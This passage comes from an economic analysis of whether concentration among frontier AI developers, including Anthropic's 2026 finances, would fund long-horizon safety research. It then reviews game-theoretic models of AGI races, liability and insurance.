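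Business customers have some reasons to stay with a developer. They connect its model to their files and software, buy it through a cloud provider they already use, and train their staff on it. Korinek and Vipra think this inertia makes a dominant position considerably more stable. According to Sacra, Anthropic's existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier (a net revenue retention of about 900 percent), which suggests that few were leaving.

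But most of this spending goes to new models. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, found that models no more than six months old bring in over 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue. Customers who stay with a developer still expect it to keep up with its rivals. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI because Anthropic, its supplier, had become a competitor by releasing a product for lawyers.

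Anthropic has also committed to spend far more than its customers have committed to spend with it. Sacra reports that on September 30, 2026, customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases, which is less than the company's revenue for one quarter. Anthropic had committed to spend $895.4 billion on buying and leasing computing capacity, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. A company with such large fixed costs and so little contracted revenue isn't secure in the way Bell was, even if it is growing much faster.

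### Followers and falling prices

Some developers publish the numbers that make up their models, so anyone can run them. These open-weight models limit what the leaders can charge. Goldstein and Salib put the best open-weight models about six months behind the frontier. They also cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million in two years.

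They also point out that a model's quality rises slowly with the computing power used to train it. If the error rate is inversely proportional to the twentieth root of computing power, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would have an error rate only 12 percent higher.

The cost of using models is falling faster still. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 today would cost about 28 cents in six months and 8 cents in a year. A developer that stopped improving its models would have very little time to profit from its best one. Sacra reports that Anthropic's price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026.

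Yet many customers don't buy the cheapest model. PitchBook (2026), an investment data company, compared the token prices of seven models in July 2026 and found a range from $4.25 for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to $50 for Claude Mythos 5. PitchBook attributes this to AI agents repeating tasks when they fail, which can make an unreliable model cost more per finished job. A 12 percent difference in errors may therefore be worth a great deal. This gives the leading developers some market power and particularly rewards safety work that improves the product.

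### The accounts

Anthropic's filings before its stock market listing in November 2026 give the clearest view of a frontier developer's finances. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, reports that the company made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. Sacra's summary of the amended filing covers the next quarter too:

| Anthropic in 2026 | Amount |
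|---|---|
| Revenue, first quarter | $4.7 billion |
| Revenue, second quarter | $11.6 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter | $17.0 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.6 billion |
| Operating loss, first nine months | $1.3 billion |
| Cash from operations, first nine months | $6.6 billion |
| Net loss, first nine months | $104 billion |

Most of the net loss, about $94 billion, came from changes in the recorded value of convertible notes and similar instruments rather than from money lost. Mowshowitz explains that the notes had to be revalued because the company's shares had become more valuable. The third-quarter operating loss includes about $2 billion of charges for matching donations, without which Anthropic would have earned roughly $1.4 billion.

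PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, at about 44 percent in the second quarter. If serving one more customer costs about as much as serving the average one, that corresponds to a Lerner index of 0.44, which indicates substantial market power. This market power hasn't produced rent, because the margin has so far gone into research, training and growth, and some of it goes to suppliers. Anthropic blamed its lower adjusted profit margin in the third quarter mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing capacity.

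Investors evidently expect economic rent to come later. PitchBook calculated that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May required gross margins of 40 to 50 percent and annual revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion by 2030. OpenAI's position is less clear, although Fortune (2026) mentions reports that its finances are weaker than Anthropic's.

### Developers that older businesses support

Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, could use their advertising revenue to fund a research team for years even if their models lost every customer. Korinek and Vipra point out that Meta could afford to give away its Llama models because its income came from social media.

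This makes their funding more secure than their position in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google even though, as Goldstein and Salib observe, Google looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017. It had just invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and it had more money and computers than any start-up. Even the funds of Alphabet, Google's parent company, have limits. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), Google planned to raise $80 billion to expand its AI infrastructure.

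Cohen and Klepper's results for business units suggest that a rich parent company doesn't necessarily fund long-horizon research. Alphabet is the developer most likely to have enough money to wait for results, but its advertising revenue doesn't show whether it will.

### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

Profits that are insecure today could become secure if one developer drove out the rest. An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. For example, suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $5 billion a year to run for all its users. One developer would spend $6 billion, while two that each trained a model and split the users would spend $7 billion in total, or 17 percent more.

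Korinek and Vipra see several forces pushing the market toward monopoly. Computing costs for frontier models had grown about threefold a year, which reduces the number of developers that a market of a given size can support. User inertia protects whoever is ahead. They compare AI with earlier digital platforms, where one or a few survivors collected monopoly profits after years of fierce competition and heavy losses. If the comparison holds, today's competition is weak evidence that the market will stay competitive.

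Goldstein and Salib reply that training is cheap relative to the market it serves. In the example, if the cost of running the model rises to $50 billion, the second developer adds 2 percent to the total. The industry still fits the definition, since one developer remains cheaper than two, so their argument is better read as showing that the duplicated cost is too small to force a developer out. But it understates the fixed cost, because developers have to keep training new models. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, including the cost of serving customers.

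Korinek and Vipra left open whether costs or expected profits would grow faster. According to Anthropic's accounts, its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times what it was in the same period of 2025, while its computing costs were about 4.3 times as high. But between the second and third quarters, computing costs grew faster than revenue, rising about 78 percent while revenue rose 47 percent.

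On network effects, Korinek and Vipra agree with Goldstein and Salib that data from users isn't the main source of better models. Goldstein and Salib add that developers now improve models largely by having them practice on problems with checkable answers, which depends more on good engineering than on having many users.

The main disagreement is over whether followers can stay close. Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the developer with the best internal model uses it to build the next one sooner and moves further ahead each time. If that happens, a six-month lag could turn into a lasting one. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves this kind of self-improvement. A developer that believes this has a strong reason to put its resources into the race now, whatever it intends to do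 with secure profits later.

Goldstein and Salib think a little market power is useful, and that today's concentration may be close to ideal. A leader earns high profits for a few months, followers compete them away, and the leader has to innovate again. This cycle may well produce better models, but it is a poor way to fund a ten-year research program, because the profits from each model are gone long before the research is finished.

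They also sketch a future in which slow research might get funded without market power. In that future, set in 2045, four developers each have annual revenue of $10 trillion and a profit margin of 1 percent, which leaves each with $100 billion a year. Each could afford slow research, but with margins that thin, a rival could skip any spending that didn't help sales and charge less than a developer that paid for it.

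CNAS doesn't predict which market structure will win, but expects the outcome to depend partly on how much of the market settles for "good enough" models. It warns that the government might be unable to discipline a monopolist that had become too big to fail, and that many scattered developers would find it harder to agree on safety practices. In March 2026 a White House official said that concentration in AI was not a problem. The evidence so far on prices and the pace of new models supports that view, but it is of little use for predicting who will pay for slow research.

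As of late 2026, the frontier market is concentrated, but developers' profits are not secure. A few developers make most of the sales and have real power over their prices. Yet each could lose its lead to another within a year, and the one with the most detailed public accounts has barely begun to make money. Alphabet has secure funding, but it too could lose its lead.

Having fewer developers wouldn't automatically make a leader's future profits secure. Suppose a leader has three rivals, each of which displaces leaders at a rate of 0.15 a year. A payoff five years away is then worth about 6 percent of its face value to the leader. If the leader bought one of the rivals, this would rise to about 14 percent, and with only one rival left it would still be 29 percent, before counting any competition from open-weight models.

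## Whether a dominant developer captures enough of the benefit of safety work

A leader that secured its profits by buying out its rivals would still have a financial reason to fund only safety work whose benefit to the company exceeded its cost. Vipra and Korinek thought developers in a concentrated market might "better internalize" the risks of their models. The size of this effect depends on who gains from safety work.

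### Who gains

| Who gains | How the developer can profit from their gain | What changes if it buys its rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Higher prices or more sales | Little, though customers have fewer alternatives |
| The developer itself | Better reputation and fewer lawsuits | Little |
| Rivals | Only by licensing the method | Their gain becomes the developer's own |
| The public | Only if the law makes it pay for harm | Nothing |

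Rivals gain because they can copy a published method, and also because they share the industry's reputation. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the backlash from regulators and the public hurt the whole American nuclear industry. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that AI developers face the same problem, since one developer's carelessness could damage public trust in all of them. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, which is a reason for some caution about the article's case for insurance.)

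A merger therefore internalizes the benefit to rivals but leaves out the benefit to the public.

### A project worth $10 billion

Suppose a safety project would save AI developers $1.5 billion in lost sales and repairs and prevent $8.5 billion in harm to the public. If developers benefit in proportion to their market shares, a developer with a third of the market gains $0.5 billion and a monopolist gains $1.5 billion.

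| Cost of the project | Developer with a third of the market | Monopolist | Society's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.3 billion | Pays | Pays | $9.7 billion |
| $1 billion | Doesn't pay | Pays | $9 billion |
| $3 billion | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | $7 billion |

If a safety project would bring society $10 billion in benefits, a monopolist that captures 15 percent of them gains $1.5 billion, while a smaller developer that captures 5 percent gains $0.5 billion. Concentration therefore changes the decision only if the project costs between $0.5 billion and $1.5 billion. If it costs $3 billion, neither developer pays for it, even though the benefits to society exceed the cost.

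These figures are invented, and the result depends on how the benefit is split. If developers gained $8.5 billion and the public only $1.5 billion, a monopolist would fund almost everything worth funding. Evidence from pollution, where much of the harm also falls on outsiders, is mixed. Trout cites a 1986 study that found more pollution control in concentrated industries, and later work that contradicts it.

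The example also assumes that a monopolist sells as much as the whole industry did before. In Arrow's comparison, it sold only half as much. If the savings are proportional to sales, that would reduce the monopolist's gain from $1.5 billion to $0.75 billion. Vipra and Korinek point out that lower output can be a benefit when a product harms outsiders, but it also gives the monopolist less reason to pay for research.

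Delay reduces what any developer would pay for safety work, but much less for a firm whose market position is secure. Suppose the savings arrive in five years and interest is 10 percent. A monopolist with a 5 percent annual risk of displacement would pay at most about $0.7 billion today. A developer with a third of the market and a 39 percent annual risk of losing its position would pay at most about $25 million. Whether anyone funds a long-horizon project that costs a few hundred million dollars could therefore depend on whether a developer's position is secure. Even the monopolist would not fund the $3 billion project, although the project would still be worth about $6 billion to society today.

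### When one large firm pays for everyone

A developer doesn't need a monopoly to pay for research that helps its rivals. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained that one member of a group may supply a public good alone if its own share of the benefit is greater than the whole cost.

Suppose the project costs $0.6 billion. If three equal developers would each gain $0.5 billion, none of them funds it. If one developer has half the market and five others have a tenth each, the leader would gain $0.75 billion, so it funds the project and the other five benefit for free. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 3,333 in the first market and 3,000 in the second. In this example, the research gets done in the less concentrated market because its largest firm has a bigger share.

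Olson expected a group with one large member to supply too little of a shared good, because that member stops spending when another dollar no longer pays off for it, even if others would still benefit. His argument applies best to safety work that protects the industry's shared reputation. If the research also makes rivals' products more attractive, the leader could lose customers by sharing it.

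### When internalizing discourages disclosure

Concentration can, however, weaken the incentive to publish adverse findings. Suppose a developer discovers a flaw that affects every developer's models. Publishing it would save the public $8.5 billion but cost the industry $1.5 billion in sales. A developer with a third of the market would lose $0.5 billion, and might publish if it expected a reputation for honesty to bring in $0.8 billion in sales. A monopolist would lose the full $1.5 billion, so the same $0.8 billion gain wouldn't cover its loss.

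This is a separate problem from the replacement effect. Here the monopolist stays quiet because it has internalized its former rivals' losses.

### What customers will pay for

In 1975 the economist Michael Spence showed that a monopolist may choose the wrong level of quality even when its product affects only its customers. A firm that charges everyone the same price can raise it only as far as its least eager customers will accept, so it judges an improvement by what those customers would pay for it.

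For example, suppose a million cautious businesses would pay $40 a month for a model, or $50 for a safer version. Two million casual users would pay $20, or $21 for the safer one. A monopolist that charges everyone the same price would earn the most at $20, or at $21 if it made the model safer. The safer model would bring in another $3 million a month, although customers value the improvement at $12 million. If the improvement cost $6 million a month, the monopolist wouldn't make it.

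A monopolist will instead give safety too much weight if the people deciding whether to become customers are the ones most worried about it. This is plausible in AI, since Trout suggests that unreliable models have slowed adoption in areas such as finance. A developer can avoid much of the problem by selling a safer version at a higher price.

Vipra and Korinek raise the simpler concern that a developer has less reason to improve quality when customers can't easily leave because they have few alternatives. Neither argument supports the idea that safety work that improves the product needs a monopoly.

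### Who invests when other businesses use the model

Many people use AI through another company's product, so the developer isn't the only firm that can make it safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to several competing firms, using the example of travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about canceling a booking. In the model, the agency bears the cost of the mistake and the provider does not.

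The provider first chooses how much safety training to do. It then negotiates a fee with each firm, and each firm decides how much training to add using its own data. Finally, the firms compete for customers. The provider's training helps every firm, while a firm's own training helps only itself. Each firm's cost per unit of output, before fees, is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model and *b* is the extra cost of accidents at the model's starting level of safety. *n* is the provider's training data and *k* is the firm's. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's data is less relevant to the firm's work, and β measures how quickly accidents fall as training increases.

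The provider gains from safety only by charging higher fees. A safer model is worth more to each firm, but the firm keeps part of the extra value when it negotiates with the provider. If the provider gets half of that value through a flat subscription fee, and ρ is one half, it does only about a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry, as long as the firms are also doing some training. Charging by usage reduces the provider's investment further.

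Each firm responds to this shortfall by adding training until it reaches the level of safety it wants, so the final product isn't necessarily less safe. The shortfall is wasteful because several firms separately pay for work that the provider could have done once.

Competition between the firms pushes their investment up. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its competitors. The firm counts those sales as a gain, but the industry as a whole gains nothing when they move from one firm to another. With *m* firms, and γ measuring how similar their products are on a scale from 0 to 1, each firm values a reduction in its costs at

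(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

times what it is worth to the industry. With four firms and γ at 0.8, the figure is 3. Tsoy therefore finds that competing firms invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit.

Adding competitors can make each firm invest less in safety. With γ still at 0.8 and β at 1, going from two firms to four lowers the level of safety each firm would choose to pay for by about 15 percent, because each firm sells less and so saves less by preventing accidents. Trout describes a similar result from a review by Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum. When firms must pay for safety research before they produce anything, more competition lowers each firm's output and its return on the research. But if customers regard the products as close substitutes, firms may compete on safety and even invest too much.

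Tsoy also sketches a market with several providers, in which fees fall but safety investment stays the same. This would mean that concentration among AI developers hardly matters, which seems too strong. In the main model, the provider's return on safety training grows with the number of firms it serves, so if two providers split the same customers, each should have less reason to invest.

The model covers smaller errors that become rarer with more training data and excludes catastrophic risk. Its main welfare measure also leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents. It is useful evidence about safety work that improves a product, but not about research meant to prevent a disaster.

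### How much society should spend

The public's share of the benefit from reducing catastrophic risk could be enormous. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million that American agencies use to value a life when they set safety policy. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per capita.

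How much to spend also depends on how well the spending works. In the main example, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction after ten years. Spending could eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year, even if it gives no weight to future generations.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including a risk from zero to 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent, mainly those where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. Jones chose the ranges, so these percentages are not the probability that each answer is right. Still, 1 percent of American GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, more than four times Anthropic's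 annualized third-quarter revenue.

A monopolist would fall far short of this benchmark if it captured as little of the benefit as in the $10 billion example. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar spent in the main example is worth about $3 to society. A developer that captured 15 percent of the benefit would get back 45 cents on that dollar, so it would spend nothing. But its owners would also want to survive, and some models of AI races include a catastrophe that harms every developer (*How the number of racing developers affects speed and safety*).

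Jones concludes that AI developers' actions have "huge externalities" and that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient. Jones raises the possibility of a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research, which would not require changing the number of developers.

### Making developers pay for harm

Legal liability can internalize harm to the public, which a merger can't do. Suppose that in the $10 billion example each developer's models cause harm in proportion to its market share, and the law makes developers pay for some or all of it. The most each developer would then spend on the project is:

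| Harm the developer must pay for | Developer with a third of the market | Monopolist |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Half | $1.9 billion | $5.8 billion |
| All | $3.3 billion | $10 billion |

With full liability, the smaller developer would pay for the $3 billion project that a monopolist without liability would refuse. With half liability, only the monopolist would pay, because two-thirds of the benefit from the smaller developer's work would still go to its rivals. Concentration can therefore strengthen the effect of liability, but liability has the larger effect in this example.

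The effect of liability also depends on which harms the law covers. Tsoy finds that moving existing accident costs from customer firms to the provider changes only the fees, because the provider passes those costs on. Liability for harm that nobody previously paid for generally raises safety investment when training can prevent most of that harm, though it also lowers profits.

A more serious limit is that companies can go bankrupt. In 1986 the legal scholar Steven Shavell explained that a "judgment-proof" firm, one that can't pay for all the harm it might cause, has too little reason to be careful.

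Suppose the $8.5 billion benefit comes from lowering the chance of an $850 billion disaster by one percentage point. Three equal developers each have $100 billion, and each accounts for a third of that reduction. A court can't collect more than $100 billion from any one developer, so full liability raises what each would spend by only about $0.3 billion, to about $0.8 billion. If the three merged, the new company would have $300 billion to lose. Liability would then add $3 billion to the $1.5 billion it already gains, so it would pay for the $3 billion project.

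This is a strong argument for concentration, but it works only if the government would let the company fail. Trout points out that governments can't credibly promise not to rescue an industry the economy depends on. A single dominant developer would probably be harder to abandon than one of three developers. And if a disaster caused human extinction, there would be no courts to award damages.

Secure profits could also make a developer more careful because a bankrupt firm's owners lose its future profits as well as its present assets. Trout describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a firm takes more care, sometimes too much, if lawsuits are the main threat to its survival. If the main threat is poor profits, as it is for a start-up running out of money, the firm cuts spending on safety. The model supports the case for secure profits, at least for release precautions against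 accidents that would bring large lawsuits.

### Insurance

Insurance can make the cost of a distant accident affect a developer's decisions now. If the law requires coverage and insurers charge careful developers less, a careful developer saves money every year, even if no accident would have happened.

The amounts insurers could cover are small compared with the possible harm. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. In mid-2025 Trout thought a liability of that size could bankrupt several AI start-ups, but not Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. Anthropic was borderline then, but by October 2026 it had several times that much on hand. For the $850 billion disaster, lowering the risk by one percentage point would save an insurer with a $20 billion limit only $0.2 billion in expected claims.

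Trout makes a better case for insurance as a way to organize research. An insurer that covers every developer benefits when all of them become safer, whichever one wins the most customers. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes. Trout proposes requiring developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialized mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. In the example, the members of a mutual could together justify spending $1.7 billion, which is their own $1.5 billion gain plus the $0.2 billion saved on claims. That is slightly more than a monopolist without liability would spend, and the developers would still compete for customers.

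Trout doubts that such an insurer would form without a law requiring it, and acknowledges that insurers seldom cooperate on research this way. Critics point to insurers that underpriced risks to win business or helped customers avoid liability through superficial safety measures. Insurers also have little reason to pay for entirely new ways of building AI that wouldn't make their customers' existing products safer. Trout expects public grants to remain essential for exploratory safety research.

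## How the number of racing developers affects speed and safety

In the example of the $10 billion project, each developer decided separately whether safety work was worth paying for. In a race, how careful a developer is also depends on how careful it expects the others to be. Most models of such races support the premise that competition moves resources from safety to speed, but they differ on whether the number of rivals matters once there are at least two.

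### A race in which caution costs points

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes an early, often-cited model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

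A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" toward the other teams. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score. Differences in capability mostly decide the race if μ, the maximum capability, is 10, but skipping precautions mostly decides it if μ is 0.5.

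In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Suppose all *n* teams choose the same safety level, and one of them lowers its own by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth *se* to it, because it replaces a rival's success. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss are equal when

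s = μ / (en)

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. When no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, each chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), where n is the number of teams, μ is the importance of capability relative to safety in winning the race, and e is how strongly each team objects to a rival winning. If μ/(ne) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and run a 50 percent risk of disaster, while five teams choose 0.2 and run an 80 percent risk.

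The formula multiplies enmity by the number of teams, so five teams with an enmity of 0.4 run the same risk as two teams with an enmity of 1. Anything that makes losing less painful, such as a share of the winner's profits, could therefore reduce risk as much as a merger.

Information makes the race more dangerous. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these risks of disaster:

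| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that learns it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety enough to overtake it.

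Public information is probably the closest case to frontier AI, because anyone can compare released models. In this case, the number of teams affects safety only by changing the size of the lead, since extra teams make a close rival more likely. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.8 points ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8 whether it has one rival or twenty. The small gaps that Korinek and Vipra reported between the top-ranked models would lead the top developer to choose very little safety.

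More teams can also reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then skimp on safety, and the winner of a large race is unlikely to be weak. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. At μ = 1, the same change raises the risk from 56 percent to 72 percent. With this enmity, five teams are safer than two only when the risk with two is already below about 5 percent.

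The model can't show whether a monopolist would spend money on safety, because the only penalty for safety in the model is lost points in the race. A team with no rivals would therefore choose complete safety.

### Dividing the same resources among more firms

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modeled firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into safety makes a firm's AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe, but it also delays the AGI and so lowers the firm's chance of building it first.

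If more firms share the same total resources, they devote more of them to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. This is fairly direct theoretical support for the premise that competition moves resources from safety to speed, because the total stays fixed and only its use changes.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical number of firms above which a firm no longer expects to gain from achieving AGI, but expects to lose from it and races anyway. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Wioletta Dziuda's explanation: "Because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would hurt a firm even if it stayed out of the race.

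Suppose a firm values its own success at 60, a rival's success at 0 and a catastrophe at −100, and AGI has a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The expected value of winning is then 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 100 = −4. If a rival wins with an equally dangerous system, the firm's expected value is −40. The firm would rather win than lose, but it would be better off if nobody built AGI.

Extra resources always speed up the race, but they lower the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe when the number of firms is below the critical number and raise it when the number is above. This qualifies the argument from organizational slack, because giving a developer more money may make it more careful in a market with two developers but more dangerous in a market with eight. The critical number for frontier AI would depend on how large the prize is and how well safety spending works.

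Consolidation is one of several policies that can help in this model. Another is a public developer that puts safety before speed, which would reduce risk by adding a competitor. Firms can also benefit from a common rule because it relieves the pressure to keep up. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, quoted by UChicago Harris, notes that companies asking for regulation need not be acting out of public spirit. Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission has doubted such requests, but a developer may want limits for selfish reasons without wanting to keep out competitors.

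### Why shared ruin may not deter a racer

One might expect a large enough catastrophe to frighten everyone into slowing down. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, explains why it might not. Two players can each deploy an AGI worth *V* at a cost of *I*. It is safe with probability *q*, and otherwise it causes ruin that costs each player *D*. The player that doesn't deploy gets a share, *S*, of the value of a safe system. Their expected payoffs are

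leader: (1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − I

follower: SqV − (1 − q)D

The expected cost of ruin, (1 − q)D, is the same for both players. It therefore drops out when a player compares leading with following, and leading is better whenever

V > I / ((1 − 2S)q)

Suppose *q* is 0.8, *I* is $10 billion, *D* is $100 billion and the follower gets nothing. A player prefers leading to following if the system is worth more than $12.5 billion, but expects to gain from deploying it only if it is worth more than $37.5 billion. If the system is worth $20 billion, the leader expects to lose $14 billion but still deploys, because it would expect to lose $20 billion as the follower.

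If ruin costs $1 trillion instead, the system has to be worth $262.5 billion to break even, but a player still prefers to lead once it is worth $12.5 billion. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens this range but doesn't lead any player to wait.

The problem gets worse when developers believe their rivals are careless. Suppose a developer thinks its own system is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 percent. If ruin would cost $100 billion, the developer is willing to deploy even a system worth nothing, because going first lowers the expected cost of ruin from $30 billion to $20 billion. Tan cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI as leaders who have justified racing in roughly this way.

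The argument depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy an equally dangerous system if the developer waits. If waiting leads the rival to wait too, the alternative to losing $14 billion is losing nothing. Tan describes work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which mutual restraint is stable when the expected cost of misalignment is larger than the advantage of going first. Tan's reply is that they modeled the choice before a race begins, while *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concerns a race already under way. That seems too strict, since developers keep choosing their speed during a race. In a model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), level rivals sometimes pause together. (*Whether rivals can agree on safety without merging* covers this possibility.)

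The case in Tan most relevant to market structure is a leader that knows its rival can't deploy for a long time. The leader can compare deploying with waiting instead of with losing, so it doesn't deploy until the system is worth $37.5 billion. This supports the idea that a secure lead makes a developer more careful. The leader still isn't careful enough, because the system would have to be worth $62.5 billion to justify the expected cost to both players, and that figure leaves out the cost to everyone else.

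Sharing the value of a safe system could produce the same result without a secure monopoly. If the follower received 40 percent of that value, a player would prefer to lead only above $62.5 billion, even with two equal rivals. But reducing the number of rivals from five to two would have no effect. Tan expects the cost of ruin not to affect the comparison for any number of players above one.

### How much risk a developer will accept to save a month

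*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies how the incentive to hurry changes as the number of developers grows. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to devote to capability research. Developers that finish earlier are more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any developer destroys every developer's future profits.

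Slowing down gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. Gan defines the value of a month, *V*, as the reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay. Total hazard is the monthly risk added up over the period, so a *V* of 1 percent means that the total falls by 0.01. If only one of *N* developers takes an extra month, total hazard falls by only *V/N*.

That developer also gives something up. It receives its profits a month later, which costs it *r*, the monthly discount rate. Its odds of winning the prize get worse too, at a cost of κ(N − 1)π/N. Here κ measures how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers together stand to gain. The developer stops slowing down when the benefit and the cost are equal:

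V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying by *N* gives the racing hurdle, the value that a month must have before a racing developer will accept the delay:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With three developers, *r* is 0.25 percent, κ is 0.075 and π is 0.5. A month's delay reduces a developer's expected payoff by 0.25 percent through discounting and 2.5 percent through worse odds, or 2.75 percent in total. Since its own delay removes only a third of the hazard that a general delay would, the hurdle is three times that total, or about 8.3 percent.

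| Developers | Nr | κ(N − 1)π | Racing hurdle, per month | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

When the number of developers rises from two to four, the prize share, π, falls from 0.6 to 0.43 because the prize becomes a smaller part of the total. The hurdle still rises, because each developer has more rivals to take the prize from.

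With one developer, the formula gives a hurdle of *r*, or 0.25 percent. Going from one developer to two therefore multiplies the hurdle by 20, while going from two to four only doubles it. A single developer in this model would spend less than a tenth of a percent of its compute on capability research and take 69 months. A real monopolist would hardly go that slowly, because its customers and shareholders would be waiting for better AI systems, and the model leaves out revenue earned along the way.

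Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three developers would race at that speed. The catastrophe probabilities therefore aren't forecasts. The result for three developers is an input, and the model shows how the risk changes as the number of developers changes. If full-speed development carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead, the fitted hurdle for three developers falls from 8.3 to 1.7 percent. If the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes developers choose the assumed speed.

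Gan also fixes each developer's safety work at 5 percent of its compute. Because the model doesn't count revenue from customers, a developer free to choose would move compute from customers to safety. In this model, competition therefore can't reduce safety's share of compute, and all its harm comes from speed. Raising every developer's safety share to 25 percent lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent. Developers respond to the lower risk by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their compute, which limits the reduction. Five times as much safety work has about the same effect as having two developers instead of three.

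Making the contest less decisive works slightly better than either. If κ is half as large, three developers run a 49 percent risk. (A common rule on research shares would bring it down to about 6 percent.)

Speed also matters for long-horizon safety research, even if a race doesn't change that research's budget. In the model, a takeoff period lasts 9.7 months longer with two developers than with three. The safety knowledge gained in those extra months reduces the danger from a system of a given capability, developed at a given pace, by 57 percent.

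### Whether a third or fourth rival adds danger

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached the nearly opposite conclusion that two racers are the worst case and each additional one makes the race safer.

Polborn's historical example is the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to run that risk, but later agreed to go ahead because the calculated chance was below about three in a million. Polborn thinks such precision was a fantasy, since the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model.

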